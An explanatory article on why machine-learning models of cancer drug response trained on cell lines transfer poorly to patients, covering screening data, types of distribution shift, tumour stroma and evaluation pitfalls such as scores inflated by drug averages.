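# From cell lines to patients: how machine-learning models of cancer outcome transfer, and why they need retraining on patients

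## What is measured in cell lines and what happens to patients

Drug response prediction uses measurements of a cancer before treatment to forecast whether a given drug will work against it. Closely related models forecast how long a patient will live or whether the disease will come back. Most machine-learning models of drug response learn from cancer cell lines, which are cells taken from one patient's tumour that have kept dividing in laboratory dishes ever since. Trastulla, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2022) recount in *Computational estimation of quality and clinical relevance of cancer cell lines* that the oldest human line dates from 1951 and came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. They expect cell lines to remain the main source of data for this kind of work for the foreseeable future, because testing them is cheap and easy to scale.

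Far more drug-response data exist for cell lines than for patients. Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC), a public database, held 333,292 drug-sensitivity results in its older dataset and 243,466 in its newer one as of October 2023. For patients, the obvious source is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour profiles with clinical records for some of the patients. *p53 mutation-associated prognosis across cancer types underlines hematological malignancy* (2025) drew on 9,875 of its primary tumours, of 33 types. But a model of drug response needs a profile, a named drug and a recorded result for the same person. *Anticancer drug response prediction integrating multi-omics pathway-based difference features* (2025) screened TCGA for patients with all three and found 1,521, covering 142 drugs and 3,393 patient-drug pairs. That is about 24 patients per drug, against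 roughly 820 cell lines per drug in the newer GDSC dataset.

Even 24 is generous, because the average patient in that count appears under more than two drugs. *The Clinical and Molecular Characterization of Gastric Cancer Patients in Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau* (2020) took TCGA responses that an earlier group had curated, excluded possible drug combinations and chemotherapy before surgery, and kept 1,029 patients. *Tissue-guided LASSO for prediction of clinical drug response using preclinical samples* (2020) needed drugs that also appear in GDSC, and found 531 tumours across 23 of them. Outside TCGA, Geeleher, Cox and Huang (2014), in *Clinical drug response can be predicted using baseline gene expression levels*, reported knowing of only four public trials with a single drug, a tumour profile from before treatment and more than 20 patients.

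### A cell line in the dish

Before testing drugs on a cell line, the laboratory measures the line's gene expression, which is how much RNA the cells are making from each gene. The result is a list of many thousands of numbers. According to Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer's *Help and Documentation*, the project also sequences the cells' DNA, counts extra and missing copies of genes, and records chemical marks on the DNA. *Deep learning methods for drug response prediction in cancer* (Partin, Brettin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 61 neural-network models and found that about 90% of them used gene expression, alone or with other data.

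The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Drug Sensitivity* page describes the current GDSC protocol for testing a drug. Staff seed the cells into a plate with 1,536 wells, wait 24 hours, and add the drug at seven concentrations spanning about a thousandfold range. The range is based partly on drug levels measured in patients' blood. After 72 hours, a reagent makes each well glow in proportion to the living cells in it. Staff calculate the fraction of cells that survived by comparing each well with wells that got only the solvent and wells that hold no cells.

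As the dose of a drug rises, the share of cells that survive normally falls along an S-shaped curve. The IC50 is the concentration at which that curve passes 50%. If 90% of the cells survive 0.1 micromolar, 50% survive 1 micromolar and 15% survive 10 micromolar, the IC50 is 1 micromolar. A lower IC50 means a more sensitive cell line. Models usually predict the natural logarithm of the IC50, so 1 micromolar becomes 0 and 0.1 micromolar becomes −2.3. GDSC fits all its curves together, with a separate steepness for each cell line and a separate position for each pairing of cell line and drug, so data from well-measured curves help stabilize the fits to noisy ones.

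Some IC50s are extrapolated. When most cells survive the highest dose tested, the fitted curve crosses 50% above the tested range, and the database still records that dose as the IC50. Geeleher and colleagues found that this was common for targeted drugs, which are designed to act on a particular molecule. The uncertainty around these drugs' IC50s was more than twice as wide as for conventional chemotherapy.

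The US National Cancer Institute prefers a different measure, the GI50, which takes account of how many cells were there at the start. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI-60 Screening Methodology* defines percentage growth as

100 × (T − T₀) / (C − T₀)

where T₀ is the amount of cells when the drug goes in, C is the amount in untreated wells at the end, and T is the amount in treated wells at the end. The GI50 is the dose that brings this to 50. Suppose a well starts with 10,000 cells and would reach 50,000 without the drug. At the GI50 it reaches 30,000, half the normal growth. At the IC50 it reaches 25,000, half the normal final count.

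In both cases, there are at least two and a half times as many cancer cells as at the start, so a "half-effective" dose in the dish slows the cancer's growth without stopping it. A patient whose tumour grew this much between two scans would be recorded as getting worse.

### The main screens

Four collections supply nearly all the cell-line data that matters below.

| Screen | Cell lines tested | Compounds |
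|---|---|---|
| NCI-60 | 60 | over 100,000 |
| GDSC1 (older GDSC dataset) | 970 | 403 |
| GDSC2 (newer GDSC dataset) | 969 | 297 |
| Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE), 2012 | 479 | 24 |
| Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal (CTRP), version 2 | 860 | 481 |

The NCI-60, which has been running since 1990, differs from the others. The figure for its compounds comes from the National Cancer Institute's *CellMiner* database. Its 60 lines cover nine cancer types, and its renewed version exposes them to each compound for three days instead of the original two, according to NCI Frederick's *NCI-60 HTS384*. This design suits machine learning less well than it suits chemists who want to compare compounds, because a model learning which genes matter for one drug has at most 60 examples, and genetic testing has shown that three pairs of the lines are near-duplicates.

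Later projects used more cell lines. *The Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia enables predictive modeling of anticancer drug sensitivity* (Barretina, Caponigro and colleagues, 2012) reports molecular profiles of 947 lines and drug tests on about half of them. According to the Broad Institute's *Identifying and targeting cancer dependencies with small molecules*, CTRP uses CCLE's molecular profiles and adds many more compounds. Published counts for the same screen rarely agree exactly. *Topology‐Aware Deep Learning on Higher‐Order Structures for Drug Response Prediction* (2026), for example, reports 545 drugs and 887 lines for the same version of CTRP.

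### A patient in the clinic

A patient's record also begins with a sample, taken by biopsy. The laboratory usually measures gene expression in bulk, as an average over every cell in the sample, including immune cells and blood vessel cells that a dish of cancer cells lacks. The patient then starts treatment, often with several drugs at once and sometimes with surgery or radiotherapy as well. A cell line can provide a dose-response curve for each of hundreds of drugs, but a patient's record has only one result, for the treatment the doctors chose. Doctors cannot give the same patient seven different doses, or repeat the same months without the drug.

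That result comes in several forms. For solid tumours, doctors usually use scans to assign one of four RECIST categories. In a complete response, the tumour disappears. In a partial response, it shrinks by at least 30%. In progressive disease, it grows by at least 20% or new tumours appear. Anything in between is stable disease. Modellers generally count patients with a complete or partial response as "responders" and the rest as "non-responders".

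When patients get drugs before surgery, a pathologist can examine the removed tissue. If no invasive cancer remains, the patient has a pathological complete response. Other trials measure how much of the tumour remains. In the docetaxel trial that Geeleher and colleagues used, 24 women with breast cancer had a biopsy, then four cycles of the drug, and the investigators called a tumour sensitive if 25% or less of it remained. A tumour that shrank by 40% would be resistant in that trial but a partial response under RECIST. A bortezomib trial in myeloma, a blood cancer, used a looser definition, counting even "minimal" responses as successes. The definition of "responder" therefore varies between datasets, and this alone can change a model's score.

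The remaining outcomes are the times to relapse or progression, to death from the cancer, and to death from any cause. They matter most to patients but are the hardest to tie to a drug, since a tumour profile may predict survival whichever treatment the patient gets. They are also often incomplete. If a patient was alive at their last appointment, four years after diagnosis, we know only that they survived at least four years. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Survival analysis methods can use it without treating the patient as having died on the day of that appointment.

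### From gene readings to a prediction

The simplest useful model is a weighted sum. Each gene gets a weight, and the prediction for a cell line is

predicted ln IC50 = b + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₚgₚ

where g₁ to gₚ are the line's expression readings and b is a constant. Take two genes, with readings on a scale where 0 is average. If b is 1.0, the weights are −0.5 and 0.3, and a line reads +2 on the first gene and −1 on the second, the prediction is 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.3, or an IC50 of about 0.74 micromolar. High expression of the first gene goes with sensitivity, high expression of the second with resistance.

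Fitting means choosing the weights. With two genes, one could pick those that make the squared errors on the training lines as small as possible. With thousands of genes and only several hundred lines this breaks down, because endless different sets of weights fit the training lines perfectly and most are nonsense. Geeleher and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

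In ridge regression, the penalty λ discourages large weights, so the fit spreads small contributions over all the genes. Among several methods trained on almost 700 GDSC lines, including random forests, ridge regression consistently did best. Barretina and colleagues used a related method, the elastic net, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Out of more than 50,000 candidate features, the top four predictors of sensitivity to a drug that blocks the protein MEK included mutations in BRAF and NRAS, two genes whose proteins act in the same growth-signalling chain as MEK. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but they learn from the same kinds of data.

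To use such a model on a patient, one multiplies its weights by the readings from the patient's biopsy. The result is a predicted IC50 for a person, a quantity that nobody has measured or could measure. At best, it ranks patients from most to least likely to respond. Predicting whether a given patient will respond requires a cut-off, and estimating the probability of response requires data from patients with known outcomes.

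Models trained directly on patients can predict their outcomes without relying on cell-line measurements. *Drug response in the era of precision medicine* (Okyere, Bravo-Merodio and colleagues, 2025) lists logistic regression among the field's traditional tools. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of its inputs into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Cox regression similarly models the time to relapse or death.

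### Measures of performance

**ROC AUC** is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder. With 4 responders and 5 non-responders there are 20 possible pairs, and if the responder ranks higher in 15 of them the ROC AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The docetaxel model scored 0.81 on its 24 patients. (Papers on cell lines also write "AUC" for the area under the dose-response curve, which has nothing to do with this.)

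**An odds ratio** compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 40 of 100 patients with a high score respond and 20 of 100 with a low score do, the odds of response are 40 to 60 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second. The odds ratio is 0.67 / 0.25, or about 2.7, although the response rate is only twice as high. Readers who mistake the odds ratio for the ratio of response rates will overrate the model.

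A **hazard ratio** compares the rates at which events happen in two groups, among the people still at risk. If 2 in every 100 surviving patients die each month in one group and 4 in every 100 in the other, the hazard ratio is about 0.5. This does not mean that half as many patients will have died in the end, because the ratio compares rates, not total deaths.

A **confidence interval** is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If 12 of 20 patients respond, the response rate is 60% and the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If 120 of 200 respond, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Most patient datasets in this field have closer to 20 patients than 200, so the interval is often more informative than the rate itself.

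**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 50 patients a 30% chance of response, about 15 should respond. If only 5 do, the model is badly calibrated. Its ROC AUC could still be excellent, because ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and dividing every prediction by three doesn't change the ranking. A doctor weighing a toxic drug against a milder one needs the probability as well as the ranking. A raw predicted IC50 is not a probability, so this check does not apply to it.

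### Source and target domains

In machine learning, the source domain is the population that supplied the training data, here cell lines, and the target domain is the population on which the model is meant to be used, here patients. Some systems fall between the two, such as organoids, which are small three-dimensional cultures, and patient-derived xenografts, which are pieces of a patient's tumour growing in mice. Partin and colleagues treat the choice of domains as shaping every later step, from preparing the data to judging the results. Some models in their review are trained on cell lines and use patient data only in the final test, while others use both in training.

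A target domain has to be specific to be useful, such as people with relapsed myeloma who are about to receive bortezomib alone and whose gene expression was measured on a particular type of chip. "Cancer patients" is too broad, because response rates, earlier treatments and even the method of measuring expression differ between clinics and diseases. A team can count its records of patients who fit a specific definition, and it usually has a few dozen.

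## The ways in which patients differ from the training data

A model trained on cell lines captures how measurements relate to outcomes in the dish. Let X be the measurements, such as gene expression, and Y the outcome, either response or no response. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of measurements and outcome occurs. Distribution shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between the cell lines and the patients.

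There are two equivalent ways to split the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each set of measurements is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of a response given those measurements. P(Y) is the overall response rate, and P(X|Y) is how common each set of measurements is among responders and among non-responders.

Suppose a single gene is either high or low in each cell line. It is high in half of the lines, and 80% of those respond to the drug, compared with 20% of the lines where it is low. The overall response rate is therefore 50%.

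In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose only 40% of patients have a high reading, but 80% of those patients still respond, as do 20% of the rest. The overall response rate drops to 44%, but the forecast for each patient is still right.

In **label shift**, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Among the cell lines, 80% of responders and 20% of non-responders have a high reading. If patients respond less often than the cell lines but those two percentages stay the same, this is pure label shift.

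In **concept shift**, the same measurement implies a different chance of the outcome, P(Y|X). Label shift also changes P(Y|X), because if fewer patients respond overall, fewer of those with a high reading respond. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes the two by reserving "concept shift" for cases where P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both change. The distinction matters because a simple formula corrects for label shift, but none exists for concept shift.

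### Correcting for a lower response rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds of response for a patient with measurements X are

overall odds of response × P(X | response) / P(X | no response)

Label shift changes only the overall odds, so

corrected odds = original odds × (overall odds in patients / overall odds in training data)

Suppose the training data are balanced, for instance because the modeller labelled the more sensitive half of the cell lines "responders", so the overall odds of response are 1. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4. If 14% of patients respond, the overall odds in patients are 0.14/0.86, or 0.163. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.163 = 0.65, or a probability of 0.65/1.65, about 39%.

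The correction lowers a forecast of 50% to 14%, and a patient whose uncorrected forecast is 86% has an even chance of responding. The ranking of patients stays the same because the correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

Label-shift correction requires only one fact about patients, their response rate, which is often available from a published trial. But it also assumes that patients who respond to a drug have similar measurements to cell lines that respond. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends the label-shift assumption when the outcome causes the measurements, as a disease causes symptoms. With drug response, the biopsy is taken before the outcome, so the outcome cannot have caused the measurements.

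The usual reasons for a low response rate also change which patients respond. If a tumour receives only half as much drug as the cells in the dish did, only the most sensitive tumours will shrink, and their readings will be more extreme than those of the average responding cell line. In the example, 39% is probably a much better forecast than 80%, but it could still be far off.

### Stroma and immune cells

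Besides immune cells, a biopsy contains stroma, the tumour's supporting tissue, which is largely blood vessels and fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue. Stromal cells can greatly change a bulk reading. Suppose each cancer cell makes 10 units of RNA from some gene and each stromal cell makes 100. The reading is 10 for a dish of cancer cells, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 for a biopsy that is 90% cancer cells and 10% stromal cells, and 55 for a biopsy that is half of each, although the cancer cells are identical in all three.

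DNA measurements change too. In *A translational colorectal cancer organoid biobank mirrors patients' tumor histology*, the share of DNA copies carrying the tumour's mutations was on average about 32% higher in organoids than in the patient samples they were grown from, probably because the organoids lacked the stroma's unmutated DNA.

A shift in the readings would be manageable if a given reading still meant the same thing. Stroma can break that as well. Return to the gene that reads high or low, and suppose again that 40% of patients read high. If every high reading comes from cancer cells, 80% of those patients respond, just as in the cell lines. Now suppose that three quarters of the high readings come from stroma around tumours whose own cells express little of the gene. These tumours respond like any other low-expressing tumour, 20% of the time. The response rate among patients with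 a high reading is then

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

or 35%. In both cases 40% of patients read high, so no amount of data on this gene from patients with unknown outcomes can tell the two cases apart. Readings from other genes might help. If fibroblast genes were also high in the same biopsies, that would be a warning.

The label-shift correction doesn't make the model's forecasts accurate here. The overall response rate is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 20% = 26%. Even with this exact rate, the corrected model predicts a 58% chance of response for a high reading and 8% for a low one, while the true figures are 35% and 20%. Estimating those figures requires data from patients with known outcomes.

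Stroma also affects how cancer cells respond to treatment. Trastulla and colleagues describe an experiment in which prostate cancer lines became less responsive to chemotherapy when they grew alongside fibroblasts. The same happened when the lines were exposed only to fluid in which fibroblasts had been growing.

### How closely cell lines resemble tumours

Cell lines differ from tumours in other ways besides lacking stroma. Aggressive and metastatic cancers are easier to grow in a dish, so cell-line collections contain too many of them. The cells then adapt to plastic and an artificial growth medium, and they keep mutating. According to Trastulla and colleagues, separately kept stocks of the same line can become different in gene expression and drug response. They also report that cell lines tend to be more sensitive than solid tumours to cell-killing chemotherapy, possibly because they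 divide faster.

Two large projects have measured the resemblance. In the first, *Evaluating the transcriptional fidelity of cancer models*, Peng, Gleyzer and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier named CancerCellNet on 8,991 TCGA tumours of 22 types. Its inputs are 1,979 comparisons between two genes in the same sample, each recorded as 1 if the first gene has the higher reading and 0 if not, which makes the classifier fairly insensitive to the instrument's scale. The votes of 2,000 decision trees, together called a random forest, give each sample a score for each tumour type. A sample counted as a match if it scored above 0.25 for its labelled cancer type. The classifier worked well on 725 tumours from a separate collection.

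Peng and colleagues then applied it to 657 cell lines, 415 patient-derived xenografts, 26 genetically engineered mouse models and 131 tumoroids (organoids grown from tumours). Most breast, cervical, colorectal, melanoma and sarcoma lines matched their labels, but no oesophageal, pancreatic or lower-grade glioma line did. In all, 188 lines resembled none of the 22 types, and belonging to a particular subtype could explain only 25 of these.

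How often a cell line was cited was a poor guide to how closely it resembled patients' tumors. The most cited breast, bladder and prostate lines all fell below the threshold, although other lines for each of these cancers scored above 0.5. The uterine lines show the selection problem. About 80% of uterine cancers are endometrioid, but the classifier assigned most of the lines to the more aggressive serous subtype.

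All four kinds of model were available for five cancers. Mouse models or tumoroids had the highest median score in four of these cancers, while an individual xenograft had the highest single score in three. This comparison is uncertain because there were far fewer mouse models and tumoroids.

Some cell lines may have scored badly because the reference tumours contained stroma. Peng and colleagues found little correlation (0.14) between the average purity of a tumour type and the scores of its cell lines, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because it rests on about 20 tumour types. They also trained a second classifier on individual cells, which avoids the problem. For melanoma, its results were largely similar to the original classifier's. But of the 31 glioblastoma lines that the original had rejected, it classified 25 as glioblastoma cells. For glioblastoma, at least, much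 of the apparent mismatch came from the mixture of cells in the reference tumours.

In the second project, Warren, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Global computational alignment of tumor and cell line transcriptional profiles*, tried to remove such differences before comparing. They combined 1,249 cell lines with 12,236 tumours. Without correction, the two groups formed separate clusters whatever the cancer type. ComBat, a standard tool for removing differences between batches of data, didn't fix this. Their own method, Celligner, works in two steps:

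1. It finds patterns of gene expression that vary much more among similar tumours than among similar cell lines, and subtracts the four strongest from all the data. One of the four closely tracked tumour purity (a correlation of −0.77 across 7,832 tumours), so this step does seem to remove signals from stroma and immune cells.
2. It looks for pairs of a cell line and a tumour that are each among the other's nearest neighbours. It then uses the differences within these pairs to move the tumour data towards the cell-line data. The tumours in these pairs had more immune activity than the lines and less activity in genes for cell division.

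To check the result, Warren and colleagues assigned each cell line the most common cancer type among its 25 most similar tumours. This matched the line's label 57% of the time, a modest improvement on 49% without correction. On the 657 lines Peng and colleagues used, the figures were 49% for Celligner and 37% for CancerCellNet. Estimates of how many lines resemble their labelled tumour type therefore depend heavily on the method.

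A more worrying finding for drug prediction is that 252 of the cell lines, about a fifth, formed a cluster that contained less than 2% of the tumours. The cluster included 91% of the thyroid lines and 82% of the lines from the brain and nervous system. These cells had lost the gene activity typical of their organ and looked mesenchymal, meaning similar to connective tissue. They were unusually resistant to drugs that block EGFR, a receptor for growth signals, and unusually sensitive to drugs that disrupt the cell's internal scaffolding.

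So a large minority of the training examples are in a state that is rare in tumour collections, and they respond differently to drugs. TCGA contains mainly primary tumours, so Warren and colleagues caution that the state may be real and more common in metastases.

This cluster is a plausible real case of the stroma example. Peng and colleagues found that six of seven melanoma lines that resembled only sarcoma also resembled fibroblasts. A mesenchymal profile can therefore come from the cancer cells when they are grown in a dish, but from ordinary fibroblasts in a biopsy. A model that links mesenchymal genes to resistance to EGFR blockers could label a sensitive tumour resistant because of the tissue around it.

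*The molecular similarity landscape of preclinical cancer models to patient tumors* (Xie, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,626 patient tumours with four kinds of preclinical model. Xenografts were the most similar to the tumours, followed by organoids, with cell lines last. The result for cell lines agrees with earlier comparisons. In all four kinds of model, genes that depend on a tumour's surroundings, such as those involved in blood vessel growth, were less active than in the tumours. Crown Bioscience, a company, funded the study, employed its authors and supplied the xenografts and organoids, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

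Recently created models do better. *A compendium of next-generation patient-derived models for diverse cancers* (ElHarouni, Al-Jazrawe and colleagues, 2026) presents 665 new models, 78% of them organoids. In a Celligner analysis, 242 of 297 models (81%) resembled the tumours they came from. This figure isn't comparable with the 57% above, because each model was compared with its own parent tumour.

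Where models and tumours differed, ElHarouni and colleagues identified three causes: the culture lost stroma and immune cells, a minor group of cancer cells took it over, or the cells changed state. The growth medium contributed to the changes in cell state. When they moved one glioblastoma model into a different medium, its shape and gene expression changed. These models should eventually be a better source domain, but nearly all existing drug-response data come from the older cell lines.

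### Doses, earlier treatment, instruments and definitions

Even when a patient's tumour cells closely match a cell line, their exposure to a drug can differ. Cells in a drug screen are exposed to a known concentration. In a patient, the gut, liver and kidneys affect how much of the drug reaches the tumour and for how long, and doctors reduce the dose if side effects become severe. Cyclophosphamide, a common chemotherapy drug, does little to most cultured cells because the liver has to convert it into its active form. Two patients with identical tumour readings can therefore have very different chances of responding, which is a form of concept shift for a model that uses only the tumour's profile.

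Earlier treatment can have the same effect. Doctors treat glioblastoma with temozolomide, which tends to work better when a DNA-repair gene called *MGMT* is switched off in the tumour. Long exposure to the drug can leave a recognisable pattern of mutations. ElHarouni and colleagues found that tumour models with this pattern were less sensitive to temozolomide, whether or not *MGMT* was switched off. A forecast based on *MGMT* alone would therefore overestimate how well the drug works in such patients.

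The kind of shift depends partly on which inputs the model uses. If the model also used the mutation pattern, and its training data included enough previously treated tumours, the same difference could become only a covariate shift.

Differences between instruments are easier to correct. A reading of 8 on a microarray, an older technology that measures gene expression by fluorescence, does not mean the same as a reading of 8 from RNA sequencing. Formally this is concept shift, but rescaling the readings can undo much of it. When Peng and colleagues compared 571 cell lines measured both ways, the CancerCellNet scores largely agreed. The effects of preservation are harder to correct. Hospitals often store biopsies in formalin and wax, which had created false mutations in some of the tumours that ElHarouni and colleagues sequenced.

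Finally, the definition of the outcome, Y, may differ. A cell line usually counts as a "responder" if its IC50 falls below some cut-off, which corresponds to none of the clinical definitions. A stricter definition lowers the response rate by removing the borderline responders. The remaining responders look different from the original group, so this is not pure label shift either.

Sometimes the relationship between a molecular marker and drug response even reverses in patients. Trastulla and colleagues cite a breast cancer example in which high expression of an insulin-like growth factor receptor was associated with resistance to the drug tamoxifen in cell lines but with sensitivity to it in patients.

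### When a model still works unchanged

Whether a model survives a shift depends on which of its properties matters. According to van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, calibration depends on P(Y|X), so it survives if only P(X) changes. ROC AUC depends on P(X|Y), so it survives if only P(Y) changes. The single-gene example shows both, with ties counted as half in the ROC AUC:

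| Population | Read high | Respond if high | Respond if low | Respond overall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Patients, mild covariate shift | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 0.79 |
| Patients, severe covariate shift | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 0.64 |
| Patients, label shift | 28% | 39% | 4% | 14% | 0.80 |
| Patients, concept shift from stroma | 40% | 35% | 20% | 26% | 0.59 |

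Severe covariate shift lowers the ROC AUC to 0.64 because most patients now have the same low reading and the model cannot tell them apart, but every forecast is still correct. Under label shift, the ROC AUC stays at 0.80 even though an uncorrected forecast of 80% is twice the true probability. A drop in ROC AUC, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts are correct.

Calibration is guaranteed only if the forecasts are right across the whole range of measurements that patients have, and cell lines don't cover that range. Warren and colleagues found no cell lines that matched chromophobe kidney cancer, so a forecast for a patient with that cancer is an extrapolation, even if the true P(Y|X) is the same in cell lines and patients.

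Van Amsterdam also describes a case in which a third factor causes both the measurement and the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the amount of smoking differs between two populations, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can both change, and so can calibration and ROC AUC. Many gene readings are probably more like yellow fingers than like smoking, because they reflect an underlying state of the cell that also determines how the cell responds to a drug.

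Transfers from cell lines to patients involve all three kinds of shift, because a single cause usually has several effects. Growing cells in a dish removes the stroma, which changes the readings. It favours fast-dividing cells, which raises the response rate to chemotherapy. It also alters the cells' state, so the same reading can accompany a different response in a patient.

Mixtures of covariate and label shift are still fairly tractable. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats any sequence of the two as a single shift, in which the ratio of the new joint distribution to the old is a factor that depends on X times a factor that depends on Y. It follows that if X is a high or low reading of one gene and Y is a yes-or-no outcome, no such mixture can change the odds ratio between them. In the cell lines, the odds of response are 4 with a high reading and 0.25 with a low one, so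 the odds ratio is 16. It stays at 16 in every row of the table except the last, where stroma cuts it to about 2.2. In that case, neither reweighting the readings nor adjusting the response rate can correct the forecasts.

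## What a good score on cell lines shows

Published models of drug response often reach correlations of about 0.9 between predicted and measured IC50s, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. These scores are based only on cell lines, so they don't include any loss of accuracy from stroma, doses or earlier treatment. Even for a new cell line, a model that scores 0.9 may be almost useless, because most of the score can come from predicting which drugs are strong.

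### Splitting the test data

To test a model, modellers hold back some of the data, train on the rest, and compare the model's predictions with the results they held back. Cross-validation repeats this until every result has been in the test set once. In ten-fold cross-validation, the test set is a different tenth of the data each time. The results of a drug screen form a grid with a row for each cell line and a column for each drug, and there are four common ways to divide it into training and test sets.

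| Held back for the test | What the model has already seen | Matching use |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of line and drug | The same line with other drugs, and the same drug on other lines | Filling gaps in a screen |
| Whole cell lines | The same drugs on other lines | Predicting response in a new patient |
| Whole tissues | The same drugs on lines from other tissues | Trying an existing drug in another cancer type |
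| Whole drugs | The same lines with other drugs | Designing new drugs |

Holding back whole cell lines comes closest to the situation of a new patient, who arrives with a tumour profile but no record of how their cancer cells responded to hundreds of drugs. When random pairs of cell lines and drugs are held back instead, the model has such a record. If a line survived 300 drugs in the training data, one can guess that it will survive the next one without using any genetic data. Codicè and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The specification game*, using 948 cell lines and 223 drugs from GDSC. On random pairs, their model did about as well without molecular data as with gene expression and protein measurements.

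Holding back whole cell lines is still a fairly easy test, because the new lines went through the same laboratory and protocol as the old ones, and the training data usually include other lines of the same cancer type. Holding back all the lines from a tissue is a fairer test of how a model would do for a patient whose cancer is rare in cell-line collections.

How much data a model effectively has also depends on its intended use. Version 2 of CTRP contains about 400,000 dose-response curves, but Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* that these come from only 886 cell lines and 545 compounds. For predictions about a new line, the sample size is closer to 886 than to 400,000. A significance test that treats every curve as independent will also overstate the certainty that one model is better than another.

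### How drug averages inflate a score

Choosing the right split doesn't solve the problem if the modeller then calculates one score over all the drugs together. Suppose three cell lines have ln IC50s of −4, −3 and −2 for drug A, and 3, 4 and 5 for drug B. A model that has learned only the two averages predicts −3 for every line given drug A and 4 for every line given drug B. A common measure of fit is

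R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the overall average)

The overall average is 0.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 77.5. The model's squared errors add up to 4, so R² is 1 − 4/77.5, or about 0.95. But the model gives all three lines the same prediction for each drug. If the lines were patients, the model could not help a doctor decide which of them should get drug A.

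A model can do even worse than this and still get a good score. Suppose it predicts −2, −3 and −4 for drug A and 5, 4 and 3 for drug B. It ranks the lines in exactly the wrong order for both drugs, but its squared errors add up to 16, which gives an R² of 0.79.

This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. Real screens are prone to it because drugs work at very different concentrations. In the GDSC data that Codicè and colleagues used, the variance of average ln IC50s was 2.38 between drugs and 0.72 between cell lines.

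In one study, researchers held back whole cell lines and predicted each result using the drug's average in the training data. With results pooled across drugs, this reached a correlation of 0.85, similar to the published neural networks they tested. Their own model, which used gene expression and protein data, reached 0.87. When they calculated the correlation separately for each drug and averaged the results, the drug averages scored 0 and their model scored 0.33. The pooled correlation was therefore almost the same for a model with some ability to tell cell lines apart as for a method with none.

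Drug averages don't help doctors choose between drugs for a particular patient, because they rank the drugs in the same order for every patient. A low IC50 is also not a reason to prefer a drug. As Bernett and colleagues note, IC50s are not directly comparable between drugs given at different doses, and they don't measure harm to healthy tissue.

The simplest remedy is to score each drug separately. Another, proposed in *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response*, is to convert every result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a cell line differs from the drug's average. This removes the differences between drugs before training. Codicè and colleagues observe that it can't be used for a completely new drug, because the drug's average isn't known yet.

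The highest dose tested also helps predict a new drug's IC50, because laboratories choose each drug's dose range partly from what they already know about it. When Codicè and colleagues held whole drugs out of training, using that dose as the predicted IC50 gave a pooled correlation of 0.61, better than any of the models that lacked this information. In the GDSC data, 62% of the IC50s lay above the highest dose tested and were therefore extrapolated. Codicè and colleagues recommend instead predicting the area under the dose-response curve, which depends less on the choice of doses. They still recommend scoring each drug separately, since the areas also differ more between drugs than between cell lines.

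The same averaging problem can affect comparisons of responders with non-responders. Part of the evidence for DeepCCDS, a deep-learning model of drug sensitivity, is a comparison that pools responders across 25 drugs. Suppose two drugs are each given to 100 patients. A model predicts an ln IC50 of −3 for everyone on the first drug, of whom 60 respond, and 4 for everyone on the second, of whom 20 respond. The average prediction is −1.25 for the 80 responders and 1.67 for the 120 non-responders. The pooled ROC AUC is 0.71, although the model cannot distinguish between any two patients on the same drug. With other response rates, pooling could instead hide real skill. A pooled difference between responders and non-responders is therefore weak evidence for DeepCCDS or any similar model unless the difference also appears within individual drugs.

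### The DrEval benchmark

Bernett and colleagues built DrEval, an open-source testing system, to find out how much models learn beyond these averages. They refitted the dose-response curves from several public screens with one method, so differences in curve fitting would not affect the comparison. They trained the models on CTRP version 2 to predict ln IC50, using ten-fold cross-validation and all four ways of splitting the data.

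Three of the models came from earlier papers, including DIPK, a large neural network that combines gene expression with a description of the drug's structure. The others were standard methods such as the elastic net, random forests and simpler neural networks. Bernett and colleagues tuned the settings of every model, which matters because a new model can easily look good when compared with a badly tuned one.

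They also included predictors that use no molecular data at all. The strongest of these adds the drug's average to the cell line's average and subtracts the overall average:

prediction = line average + drug average − overall average

If a line is absent from the training data, the overall average takes the place of the line's own, which leaves just the drug average. On random pairs, these predictors explained a large share of the variation:

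| What the predictor knows | R² |
|---|---|
| Drug and cell-line averages | 0.736 |
| Drug average | 0.675 |
| Cell-line average | 0.060 |
| Tissue average | 0.025 |

About half of the real models did not significantly beat the combined averages. DIPK did comparatively well on random pairs, with a pooled correlation of 0.91, but its correlation within individual drugs was only 0.56.

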